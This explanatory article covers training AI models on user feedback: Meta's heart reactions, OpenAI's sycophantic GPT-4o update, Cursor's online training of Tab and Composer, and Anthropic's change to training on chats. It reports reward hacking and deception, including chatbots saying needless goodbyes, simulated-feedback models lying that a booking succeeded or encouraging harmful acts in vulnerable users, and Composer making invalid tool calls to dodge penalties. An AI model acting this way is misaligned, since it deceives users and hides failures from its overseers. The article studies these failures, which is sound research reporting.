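The true number may be lower, because Han and colleagues write that they "upsampled" the hearts, which can mean using the same ones repeatedly. If each appeared five times, there were 20,000 different hearts, and 20 million messages would have been enough to collect them. However, they report 100,000 conversations with hearts in their appendix, which supports the higher figure.

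Few companies have that much traffic. A small company whose chatbot has 10,000 daily users, each getting ten answers, would collect about 100 hearts a day. It would take nearly three years to reach 100,000, compared with one day for a company with 10 million daily users. After three years, most of the small company's hearts would be for answers from models it no longer used. It would do better to buy 100,000 comparisons, which each carry more information than a heart and would cost $100,000 to $1 million in total, at $1 to $10 each.

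### What the heart model could and couldn't tell

When a rater compares two answers to the same prompt, only the answers differ. But answers with hearts and answers without them come from different conversations. A reply to someone who has just said thank you is more likely to get a heart than even an excellent answer about tax. Nearly all good answers also get no heart, so they have the same label as bad ones.

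Han and colleagues tested whether a reward model can learn from labels on single answers. They randomly discarded one answer from each pair in a public set of comparisons from Anthropic, and labelled the remaining answer 1 if the rater had chosen it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples.

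The test is easier than the real problem, however. Because the researchers discarded answers at random, a thank-you and a tax question were equally likely to be labelled 1. In the product, the subject and mood of the conversation strongly affect the chance of a heart, so a reward model can predict hearts well by recognising those instead of judging the answer. The heart model scored an answer with a heart above one without in 85% of cases, but the answers came from different conversations, so the figure doesn't show how well the model chooses between two answers to one person. On manual inspection, the model also seemed poor at telling true answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

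The model did predict hearts well for whole chatbots. The researchers had it score answers from ten versions of the chatbot, none of them trained for hearts, to the same 10,000 prompts. They then compared each version's average score with the change in hearts when Meta had tested that version on users. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is high. A developer could use such a model to spot an update that users will like less before releasing it. Han and colleagues recommend this only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

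### Three chatbots and 3 million prompts

Training a chatbot for hearts alone would be risky, so Han and colleagues combined three reward models, each with its own prompts. One scored helpfulness and was trained on paid raters' comparisons. Another penalised unsafe answers to prompts designed to provoke them. The third was the heart model. The researchers started from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which wrote four answers to each prompt, and training pushed it towards the one with the highest score.

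Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. This produced three chatbots that differed only in how strongly training rewarded hearts. Meta then randomly assigned users to them, and each chatbot answered at least 1 million prompts.

| | Hearts not rewarded | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
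| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on safety prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Harmless requests refused | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain in hearts is solid, but the 9.7% gain is less certain. It amounts to 97 extra hearts per million prompts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 18.7%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, though one user can give many hearts. If repeat hearts from the same users raised the variance by a fifth, the gain would no longer be statistically significant.

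Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little, because adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores would change them without changing how the model compares answers. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a better idea of the size. If we treat the averages as scores of single answers, a gap of 0.07 means that raters would prefer the original chatbot's answer about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 means about 56%. The chatbot with the larger weight on hearts therefore became noticeably, but not drastically, less helpful. Unsafe answers rose by a little over one percentage point at either weight.

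The helpfulness score comes from paid raters, whose standards Han and colleagues set out to question, so users may have wanted something the score doesn't measure. But the researchers don't report whether users of the new chatbots came back more often, even though return visits were their main evidence for choosing hearts. Some of what the chatbots learned also can't have been what users wanted.

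### "Bye! Sending Love!"

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Both chatbots trained for hearts sometimes said goodbye when nobody was leaving. The one with the smaller weight on hearts answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day. The one with the larger weight said goodbye to a user who typed gibberish, and again after each further message. Both also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original chatbot.

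This is reward hacking, and Han and colleagues noticed it easily because they could count the word "bye". But the farewells explain little of the 28% gain. The share of answers containing one rose by about 2 percentage points, and if each of those answers was twice as likely as usual to get a heart, that adds only about 2% to the total. Most of the gain must have come from something else, probably the more cheerful tone, which is harder to judge. Answers had more exclamation marks and warmer wording, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship advice and casual chat. A warmer tone may be a real improvement in those conversations, but it may not be in a conversation about a risky decision.

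Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness model also gives the answer a high score, so that a goodbye would be rewarded at the end of a conversation but not at the start. They didn't test this. In practice, they tried several weights and chose a small one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more serious version of the problem with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

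By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its other changes included fresher data and a different use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier chats). Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

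OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each of the changes may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says user feedback "likely" amplified the shift because it can sometimes favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

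A small change in weights can have a large effect of this kind. OpenAI hasn't published its numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If thumbs have a weight of 0.5, the frank answer scores higher, by 1.2 to 1.05. If they have a weight of 1, the flattering answer scores higher, by 1.5 to 1.4. Training would switch from favouring frankness to favouring flattery once the weight passed 0.8.

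Meta's experiment makes this explanation more credible because it changed only the weight on hearts, and the helpfulness score fell as that weight rose. OpenAI had changed several things at once and couldn't separate their effects. However, Meta measured cheerfulness and farewells and didn't test for sycophancy.

It is also unclear how new the thumbs signal was. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* states that OpenAI already used thumbs to teach its models how to behave, and attributes the update's problems to focusing "too much on short-term feedback". The later account calls them an additional reward signal. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used thumbs in some other way, such as choosing training examples, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

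### Why the tests didn't stop it

Before a release, OpenAI runs A/B tests with a small number of users, measuring thumbs ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and how much people use the product. The April update did well in these tests. But OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, so an increase in them would be expected whether or not the answers had improved.

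OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none measured sycophancy, which its published rules for its models discourage. The best warning came from staff who try out each model by hand. Some felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", though they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than these impressions when it released the update, and later said this was the wrong decision.

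Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to manual testing, to let some volunteers try certain models early, and to announce even small updates. It didn't promise to stop training on thumbs ratings, which it still considers often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

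### Who reacts, and to what

Meta's low rate of hearts is fairly typical of feedback that users give deliberately. *UXBench* (2026) counts 65 dislikes in a sample of 40,000 sessions with an AI assistant, compared with 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that programmers using a tool called Cider Chat clicked a thumb on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

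A small sample can still be accurate if it resembles the whole. The trouble is that people tend to react when an answer has delighted or, more often, annoyed them. Let q be the share of answers that users are happy with, and let k be how many times likelier an unhappy user is to react than a happy one. The share of positive reactions is then:

q / (q + (1 − q) × k)

If users are happy with 83% of answers and unhappy users are 9.5 times as likely to react, only 34% of the reactions will be positive. Those two percentages come from a real product, which Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite as an example. (Their source is an earlier publication of their own correction method, so the 83% is an estimate that depends on the method.)

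A model trained on such data learns most from the people with the strongest feelings, and also from reactions to things other than the quality of the answer. A user who asks for something dangerous won't reward a polite refusal, and one who misattributes a quote to Einstein may resent being corrected. Meta's heart model sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals. Han and colleagues tried removing such examples with a small safety classifier, but this helped only slightly, so they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also considers refusals and badly worded prompts, besides poor answers, as explanations for negative feedback.

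### Correcting the average

Morandi and Viswanathan try to estimate the quality of a chatbot's answers from sparse thumbs ratings. They group conversations by topic, estimate the quality within each group, and weight each group by its share of all conversations rather than its share of the feedback, so that a topic that attracts many complaints doesn't dominate the result. Unhappy users are also more likely to react within each topic, so the method also has to assume roughly how much more likely they are. Morandi and Viswanathan use a factor of about 2.5, with a wide margin.

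They tested this by simulating users who reacted to some of about 10,000 answers, with GPT-4's scores for those answers treated as the truth. GPT-4 rated 62% of the answers as good. When unhappy users were up to ten times as likely to react, the raw share of positive feedback was 26%, and the corrected estimate was 55%. Across four strengths of bias, the corrected estimate was off by between 4 and 13 percentage points, and the raw figure by between 2.5 and 43. When happy and unhappy users were equally likely to react, the correction increased the error from 2.5 points to 12.5.

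The result depends heavily on the assumed factor. If 34% of reactions are positive, a factor of 2.5 implies that users are happy with 56% of answers, and a factor of 9.5 implies 83%. Morandi and Viswanathan say that any operator can work out this factor from its own feedback data, which seems too optimistic. An operator can count its thumbs-up and thumbs-down, but to calculate how much more likely an unhappy user is to react, it must also know how many users were unhappy, which is what it is trying to estimate.

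It could learn this by asking a random sample of users and persuading most of them to answer. Chai, an app for chatting with fictional characters, asks for a star rating on 5% of its chatbots' messages, so users don't choose when they are asked. The side-by-side choices in ChatGPT have the same advantage. Users can still ignore the request or click anything to dismiss it.

Even a perfect correction of this sort would be of limited use for training, because it estimates the average quality of the answers and gives little information about which of the unrated ones were good.

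### Simulated users who could be manipulated

Some users sincerely like answers that are bad for them, and correcting for which users react would not remove that problem. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied where this could lead before the GPT-4o incident. The researchers trained small models on thumbs from users simulated by another language model. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which accepts single ratings.

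In one setting, people tempted by drugs, theft or violence talked to a chatbot as if it were a therapist, and gave it a thumbs-up if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage them. In another setting, a chatbot tried to book tickets using software that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

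Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the therapy setting susceptible, meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from details about them in the conversation, and it gave them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else sensible advice. This raises the total reward, since the susceptible users rate the chatbot more highly and everyone else rates it as before. The share of positive ratings can rise by at most 2 percentage points, which would look like a modest improvement in an A/B test.

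The obvious remedies only partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned instead to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change.

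The experiment is limited as evidence about real products. No real people took part, and the researchers decided in advance what the susceptible users would reward. They concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. The largest model had 27 billion parameters and dates from 2024. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes a general change in behaviour, not one confined to susceptible users. The experiment does show that a developer can't rely on averages to detect the problem, because harm to 2% of users barely changes the average.

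### What Meta does with reactions now

Meta has since published a longer account of training on user data, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which covers 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues found users' reactions unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, even though the aim was to get people to chat more, which should have made those reactions especially relevant.

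They give several reasons, some of which match what happened with the hearts. Users often skip the thumbs-up when the model asks a useful question and save it for the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs learns to write long answers instead of asking. Thumbs-up also cluster at the end of conversations, when people exchange compliments. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs greatly between activities such as romantic role-play and making images, so a reward model can predict reactions by recognising the activity. The reward model also gives too much weight to how happy the user already seemed before the last answer.

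In 2023, Chai worked around the shortage of clicks by treating a user's next message as a sign that the previous answer had been engaging (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*). This gives every answer a label, because the user either continues or stops. Chai trained a reward model on these and similar labels, and used it to pick the best of several candidate answers. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and more than 30% more users stayed. This signal makes sense for entertainment, but someone who asks how long to boil an egg and then leaves has probably had a good answer.

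Nie and colleagues kept two signals in a limited role: the thumbs-up and whether the user continued within ten minutes. The model writes several answers to real users' prompts, reward models rank them, and the next version is trained to imitate the best ones. The two signals contribute to that ranking, but paid raters' comparisons provide the main reward both in this step and in reinforcement learning.

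Overoptimisation remained a danger even when Meta relied on raters. The reward model for user conversations scored version 12's answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. A second reward model, for conversations with Meta's testers and vendors, did so only 43.7% of the time. When Meta released version 12, active users chatted 2.9% less. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

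The prompts were the part of the user data that clearly helped. In one test, Meta trained the same model twice, once on prompts from conversations with its latest version and once on prompts from older versions. Active users chatted 10.6% more with the model trained on the newer prompts. The raters' comparisons also went out of date quickly. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of raters' choices in that month's batch, but only 57.2% in October's. After it was also trained on October's comparisons, it predicted 72.1% of the choices in October's batch. The drop may reflect changes in users' conversations as well as in the model's answers, and these results don't separate the two. Either way, Meta needed a steady supply of recent conversations from its own product, and it still needed vendors to provide people to judge the answers.

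## Cursor's training on accepted and rejected code

Programmers have to decide whether to use suggested code, so they react to it far more often than chatbot users click on hearts or thumbs. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, turns those decisions into rewards for training. The company has described how it does this for its models Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit, and Composer, an agent that carries out whole tasks. It can release new versions of both several times a day, each trained on reactions to the previous version.

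### How Tab learns from the Tab key

Each time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts what they will do next. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, and the programmer can press the Tab key to accept it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports more than 400 million requests a day. At that rate, Tab handles enough requests in about five minutes to match the number of comparisons Meta bought for Llama 2 in 14 weeks. A request carries much less information than a comparison, and some produce no suggestion at all. But users label the suggestions they see by accepting or rejecting them in the course of their normal work.

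The training loop has four steps:

1. Cursor serves the current version of Tab, which behaves a little randomly so that it tries different things.
2. The editor records whether users accept its suggestions.
3. Cursor converts these records into rewards and updates the model.
4. It sends the new version to users and starts again.

One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which Tab handles 25 to 33 million requests.

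Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if there is at least a 25% chance that the user will accept it. Cursor can set the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%. Below that, the model does better by showing nothing. Any other threshold t works the same way, with rewards of 1 − t and −t.

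A threshold of 25% means one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones. Cursor can't learn that ratio from users' clicks, so it has to decide how many unwanted interruptions to accept for each useful suggestion.

This simple reward would also favour trivial suggestions. A closing bracket that users accept 90% of the time earns 0.65 on average, while a ten-line function that they accept 30% of the time earns only 0.05, even though the function saves far more typing. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and accounts for the suggestion's size.

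### From rewards to a new version

If Tab shows the same kind of suggestion 100 times and users accept it 20 times, the total reward is 20 × 0.75 − 80 × 0.25 = −5. Training then makes the suggestion less likely. If users accept it 40 times, the total is +15 and training makes it more likely. Cursor does this for all its records together with a policy gradient method, which estimates how to change the model's weights to raise the average reward J:

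∇J = average of R × ∇log π(a | s)

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, π(a | s) is the probability of that action in that state, and R is the reward. The last term, ∇log π(a | s), is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. Training moves the weights in that direction if the reward is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

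Because the reward R comes from what the user did, Cursor can train Tab without a reward model to predict users' preferences. The training still requires on-policy data, because the formula holds only if the model being updated produced the suggestions. Cursor therefore has to deploy each new version to users before it can take the next training step.

GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant, appears to have used acceptance more simply. Parth Thakkar examined its software in 2022 and found a small separate model that scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor's engineers guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance, but they don't know what GitHub trained the model to predict. A filter like this leaves the code-writing model unchanged,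 so a company can build one even if it rents that model from another firm, whereas Cursor's method requires control of the model's weights.

### Fewer suggestions, about as many accepted

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 30% of them, a rate chosen only for illustration. The new one would make 790 in the same situations, and users would accept 38.4%:

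| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 1,000 | 790 |
| Accepted | 300 | 303 |
| Rejected | 700 | 487 |

Users would therefore accept almost as many suggestions as before, or slightly more, and see about 200 fewer that they didn't want. This would help anyone who finds wrong suggestions distracting, but it doesn't mean they would get 28% more useful code.

Showing fewer suggestions could in principle account for most of the gain. A perfect filter that removed only suggestions users would have rejected, 210 of every 1,000, would raise the acceptance rate by 27%. No real filter is that good, so the suggestions themselves probably changed too. They may have become more accurate, or just safer and more predictable. The figures come from Cursor's own announcement, which gives no margins of error. Cursor also doesn't report the suggestions' average length or whether programmers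 finished their work sooner.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is harder to reward because an agent's task can involve many steps, and users don't accept the result with a single keypress. Developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments, which reproduce the computer fairly well but not the user. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor began training on real users' reactions as well.

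In each round, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and converts them into rewards. It updates the weights, then runs tests to check that the new version hasn't become noticeably worse at anything. If the new version passes, Cursor releases it. Each round takes about five hours.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These changes are small. If 80% of edits had survived before, about 82% would survive now, and if 10% of users' messages had been dissatisfied, about 9.7% would be now. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which may itself have made users less dissatisfied. Cursor doesn't give the size of the test, but a company would need about 140,000 messages in each group to reliably detect a fall from 10% to 9.7%, so a small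 company might not be able to tell whether such an update had helped.

### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Cursor designed Tab to receive zero reward when it suggests nothing, so Tab can avoid a penalty by staying silent. Cursor accidentally gave Composer a way to avoid penalties too. Composer calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and Cursor at first discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples produced no negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and penalising them.

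The other case of reward hacking was less obvious. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Some questions are useful, but the reward never made it costly to ask too many, and Composer began to edit less and less. Cursor noticed because it was monitoring the rate of edits, and changed the reward. (Meta's chatbots trained for hearts had gone the other way and asked too few questions.)

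Jackson and colleagues argue that a model finds it harder to get away with cheating with real users than in a simulation, where cheating simply raises its score. If the reward captures what users want, they write, a higher reward means a better model. But that condition is hard to meet. Both of Composer's tricks exploited the way Cursor converted behaviour into rewards, and having real users didn't prevent either. Still, their argument is stronger for code than for conversation, because a programmer who runs a broken program usually finds out that it's broken, even if the agent was pleasant.

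### Bugs that appear after the reward

Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but some bugs take much longer to appear. Suppose it writes a function that calculates delivery dates. The programmer tests it on a few orders, sees the right dates and keeps the code. Three weeks later, the clocks change and some dates are off by a day. By then, Cursor has recorded the edit as successful, and training has made similar code more likely.

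Cursor could try to trace later repairs back to the edits that caused them. But at five hours a round, Composer could go through about 100 versions before a repair made three weeks later, so the evidence would be about a model no longer in use. Cursor would have to choose between quick reactions, which are on-policy but miss bugs that surface later, and later evidence, which is more informative but out of date. It might also never see the repair if a colleague made it in another editor.

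Acceptance can also mislead within the hour. A programmer may accept a suggestion intending to rewrite most of it, or reject a correct one after changing the plan. Measuring whether an edit survives helps with the rewriting, but not with code that survives because nobody read it carefully, which seems more likely as agents write more of the code.

Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, since users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Clearer feedback should help with faults that users can see when they return. Automated tests could catch some of the faults users can't see, but neither of Cursor's accounts includes figures on how many accepted edits turned out to contain bugs.

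### Who holds the log

Cursor's users can also choose models from other companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If a programmer picks an OpenAI model, OpenAI receives the prompt and its model writes the code, which the programmer then keeps, changes or deletes in Cursor's editor. Cursor is in the best position to record that reaction, but only OpenAI can use that record to update the model.

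The user's settings determine what happens to the record. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, if a user turns off Privacy Mode, the company may store code, prompts and editor actions and train its models on them. It may also pass prompts and "limited telemetry" to the company whose model the user selected, though not for accounts opened before 15 October 2025. With Privacy Mode on, neither Cursor nor the model's supplier may train on the data. Even when programmers use their own API key and pay the supplier directly, their requests go through Cursor's servers.

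Privacy Mode is on by default for teams, as Cursor's *Privacy and data* explains, so the training data probably over-represents people who work alone. This could be a problem for Cursor's plan to adapt Composer to particular organisations, which would presumably have to let Cursor train on their code.

A company with a good log of user interactions doesn't have to build a model from scratch. According to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, Cursor based Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI whose weights anyone can download. Cursor could change those weights directly, which it can't do with a model it reaches only through OpenAI's API.

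### OpenAI and SpaceX's purchase of Cursor

Shah and Kalia reported that SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, for $60 billion in shares. SpaceX had already absorbed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which developed the Grok models. The purchase closed on 14 August, but Cursor's data had reached Grok before then. SpaceX said in June that it had been training a model jointly with Cursor for months, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that this model, Grok 4.5, came out on 8 July. Cursor said the model was trained on data that included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, which captured how users work with code and software tools.

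OpenAI was now supplying models to Cursor, an application owned by a competitor. On 28 August it announced that it would end the contract, proposed a cutoff of 12 November, and said it would not provide future models in the meantime. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It accused Twitter, now part of SpaceX, of breaking a contract after Musk bought the company, and noted that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that the admission concerned distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. OpenAI didn't accuse Cursor itself of anything and praised its team.

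A coding tool's log would be especially useful for distillation because it can show which answers programmers kept. A competitor could train a model on those answers and ignore the rest. To do this legitimately, it would need permission from the users, whose code is in the log, and from OpenAI, whose model wrote the answers.

OpenAI could withdraw from Cursor because its contract let it cancel within a limited time after a change of control. SpaceX had bought all of Cursor, so the clause clearly applied, whereas Meta's minority stake in Scale AI might not have triggered one. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to leave, since it sells Codex, a competing coding agent. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) describes the withdrawal as turning access to models into "a competitive instrument".

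The threat was fairly weak. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said OpenAI's models served about 5% of user traffic, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Programmers could also have kept using those models in Cursor with their own API keys. Ending the contract would not in itself have removed anything Cursor had stored during almost four years of working with OpenAI.

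The cutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI announced a temporary extension, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), and on 30 November SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build. Two days later the companies reached a new agreement. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement covers OpenAI's newest models, including Astra, and adds stronger protections around how SpaceX can use their outputs. OpenAI said that technical progress by both teams had made this possible.

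OpenAI described the protections only in general terms, so outsiders can't tell whether it can now detect training on its outputs or still has to rely on SpaceX's assurances. SpaceX keeps the Cursor editor and, where users allow it, the record of what they do with code from OpenAI's models. OpenAI can collect such records itself only in products it runs, such as Codex.

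## Anthropic's 2025 change of terms and the right to train on chats

A developer that logs chats from its own product still needs permission to train on them. Until autumn 2025, Anthropic's terms did not allow it to train on most chats with Claude. Since then, the company has trained on chats by default, unless the user opts out or the chat comes from a business customer.

### What Anthropic changed

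Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, the company could train on a conversation only if its safety systems had flagged it, the user had reported it, or the user had explicitly opted in. Clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down counted as reporting. According to Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024), Anthropic told users this in a dialog box when they gave feedback.

Anthropic announced the new terms on 28 August 2025 in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*. They apply to the individual plans (Free, Pro and Max) and to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, when someone uses it from an account on one of those plans. They don't apply to Claude for Work, the government and education versions of Claude, or the API, including when customers use the API through Amazon or Google.

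New users make their choice when they sign up. Existing users saw a pop-up window and had until 28 September to decide. Anthropic later moved the deadline to 8 October, after which users had to choose before they could keep using Claude.

The new terms cover only new chats and old ones that the user resumes. But according to the consumer version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may use the entire related conversation. So if someone adds one question to an old chat about their divorce, the whole chat seems to become available for training.

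Anthropic said it made the change because the data would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless chats, and would help future models with coding, analysis and reasoning. It didn't say in the announcement whether it would use the chats as a source of prompts, as implicit feedback or in some other way.

The change can't have added much explicit feedback, because Anthropic could already train on conversations that users had rated. It mainly added the far larger number of chats that nobody rates. If Claude's users resemble those in *UXBench*, who repeated or rephrased requests far more often than they clicked "dislike", most of the evidence about which answers failed was in conversations Anthropic had promised not to train on.

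### The consent screen

Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice, but its announcement didn't mention that it had already switched training on. MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) explains that to keep their chats out of training, users had to uncheck a toggle labelled as a way to "help improve Claude". Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out.

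The screen's design also drew criticism. An article by Hayden Field of The Verge, which TechYes reproduces, describes a large heading about updated terms and a big black "Accept" button, with the training choice in smaller print below. Field warned that many people might click the button without reading what they were agreeing to.

Anthropic asked every existing user to choose and let them postpone the decision or change it later, which is better than quietly editing a policy. But a click on "Accept" is weak evidence that someone wants Anthropic to train on their chats. Two equally prominent buttons, one for yes and one for no, would have given better evidence of what users wanted, though Anthropic would probably have collected much less data.

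The default setting can greatly affect how many users' chats a developer can train on. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, of whom 5% would turn training on if it were off by default and 20% would turn it off if it were on by default. (These percentages are invented.) The developer could train on the chats of 500,000 users if training were off by default and 8 million if it were on.

Anthropic has since revised its privacy policy several times but kept the opt-out. The July 2026 revision mostly concerned agents, connected apps and identity checks, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. The wording before and after that revision, as recorded by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to such documents, says Anthropic may train on chats "unless you opt out through your account settings". ConductAtlas lists a further version from September 2026 and still advises readers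 to opt out in their settings.

### From a log to a training set

Suppose a woman on Claude's free plan asks for advice about her divorce and names her husband, her employer and the antidepressant she takes. Anthropic has the chat in its logs, but has to deal with several legal and practical problems before training on it.

An AI company must tell users what it may do with their chats. Companies usually do this in a privacy policy, which few people read and which may not contain the full answer. For *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) had to consult at least six documents to work out OpenAI's practices alone.

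Anthropic also needs a legal ground for using the chat. California's privacy law, the strictest of the American state laws, gives her rights such as finding out what a company holds about her and having it deleted, but doesn't forbid the company to collect it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. For training, a company usually relies on one of two:

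- Consent means that the company gets her agreement first, and she can withdraw it.
- Legitimate interest means that the company can start without her agreement if it has a good enough reason and her rights don't outweigh it. She can object afterwards.

In the policy texts that ConductAtlas captured, Anthropic cites consent as its legal basis for feedback that users submit and legitimate interest for training more generally. The July 2026 text appears to add scientific research as a basis. So in Europe, the toggle in Claude's settings works more like a way to object than a request for consent. Consent would also be an awkward basis for this chat because it contains information about her husband, who was never asked.

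The next step is to remove personal details. Anthropic says it uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data and separates rated chats from the user's ID. Software can find a phone number fairly easily, but it is more likely to miss a sentence such as "I'm the only vet on the island", which identifies the writer without naming her.

People may also read users' chats. King and colleagues report that the policies of Google and OpenAI describe human review of chats. They also cite a Business Insider investigation in which contractors for Meta said they routinely saw information that identified users. Reporters could identify at least one person from the chats they were shown. When a developer sends real chats to a vendor's raters, those chats therefore face the same risk of being leaked or copied as the developer's own plans.

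### Retention, deletion and trained models

If the woman leaves training on, Anthropic may keep her chat for up to five years in a form that doesn't identify her, according to its help page *How long do you store my data?*. Anthropic's announcement gave a 30-day retention period for people who opt out. According to the help page, which is more specific, a chat disappears from a user's history as soon as they delete it and from Anthropic's storage within 30 days. The 30 days therefore seem to run from deletion, so a chat she never deletes could stay in her account for longer.

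Conversations that Anthropic's safety systems flag have separate retention limits of two years for the conversations and seven years for the scores those systems gave them. Anthropic can also use these conversations to train its safety systems, even if the user has opted out. It doesn't use incognito chats in training to improve Claude, whatever the user's settings.

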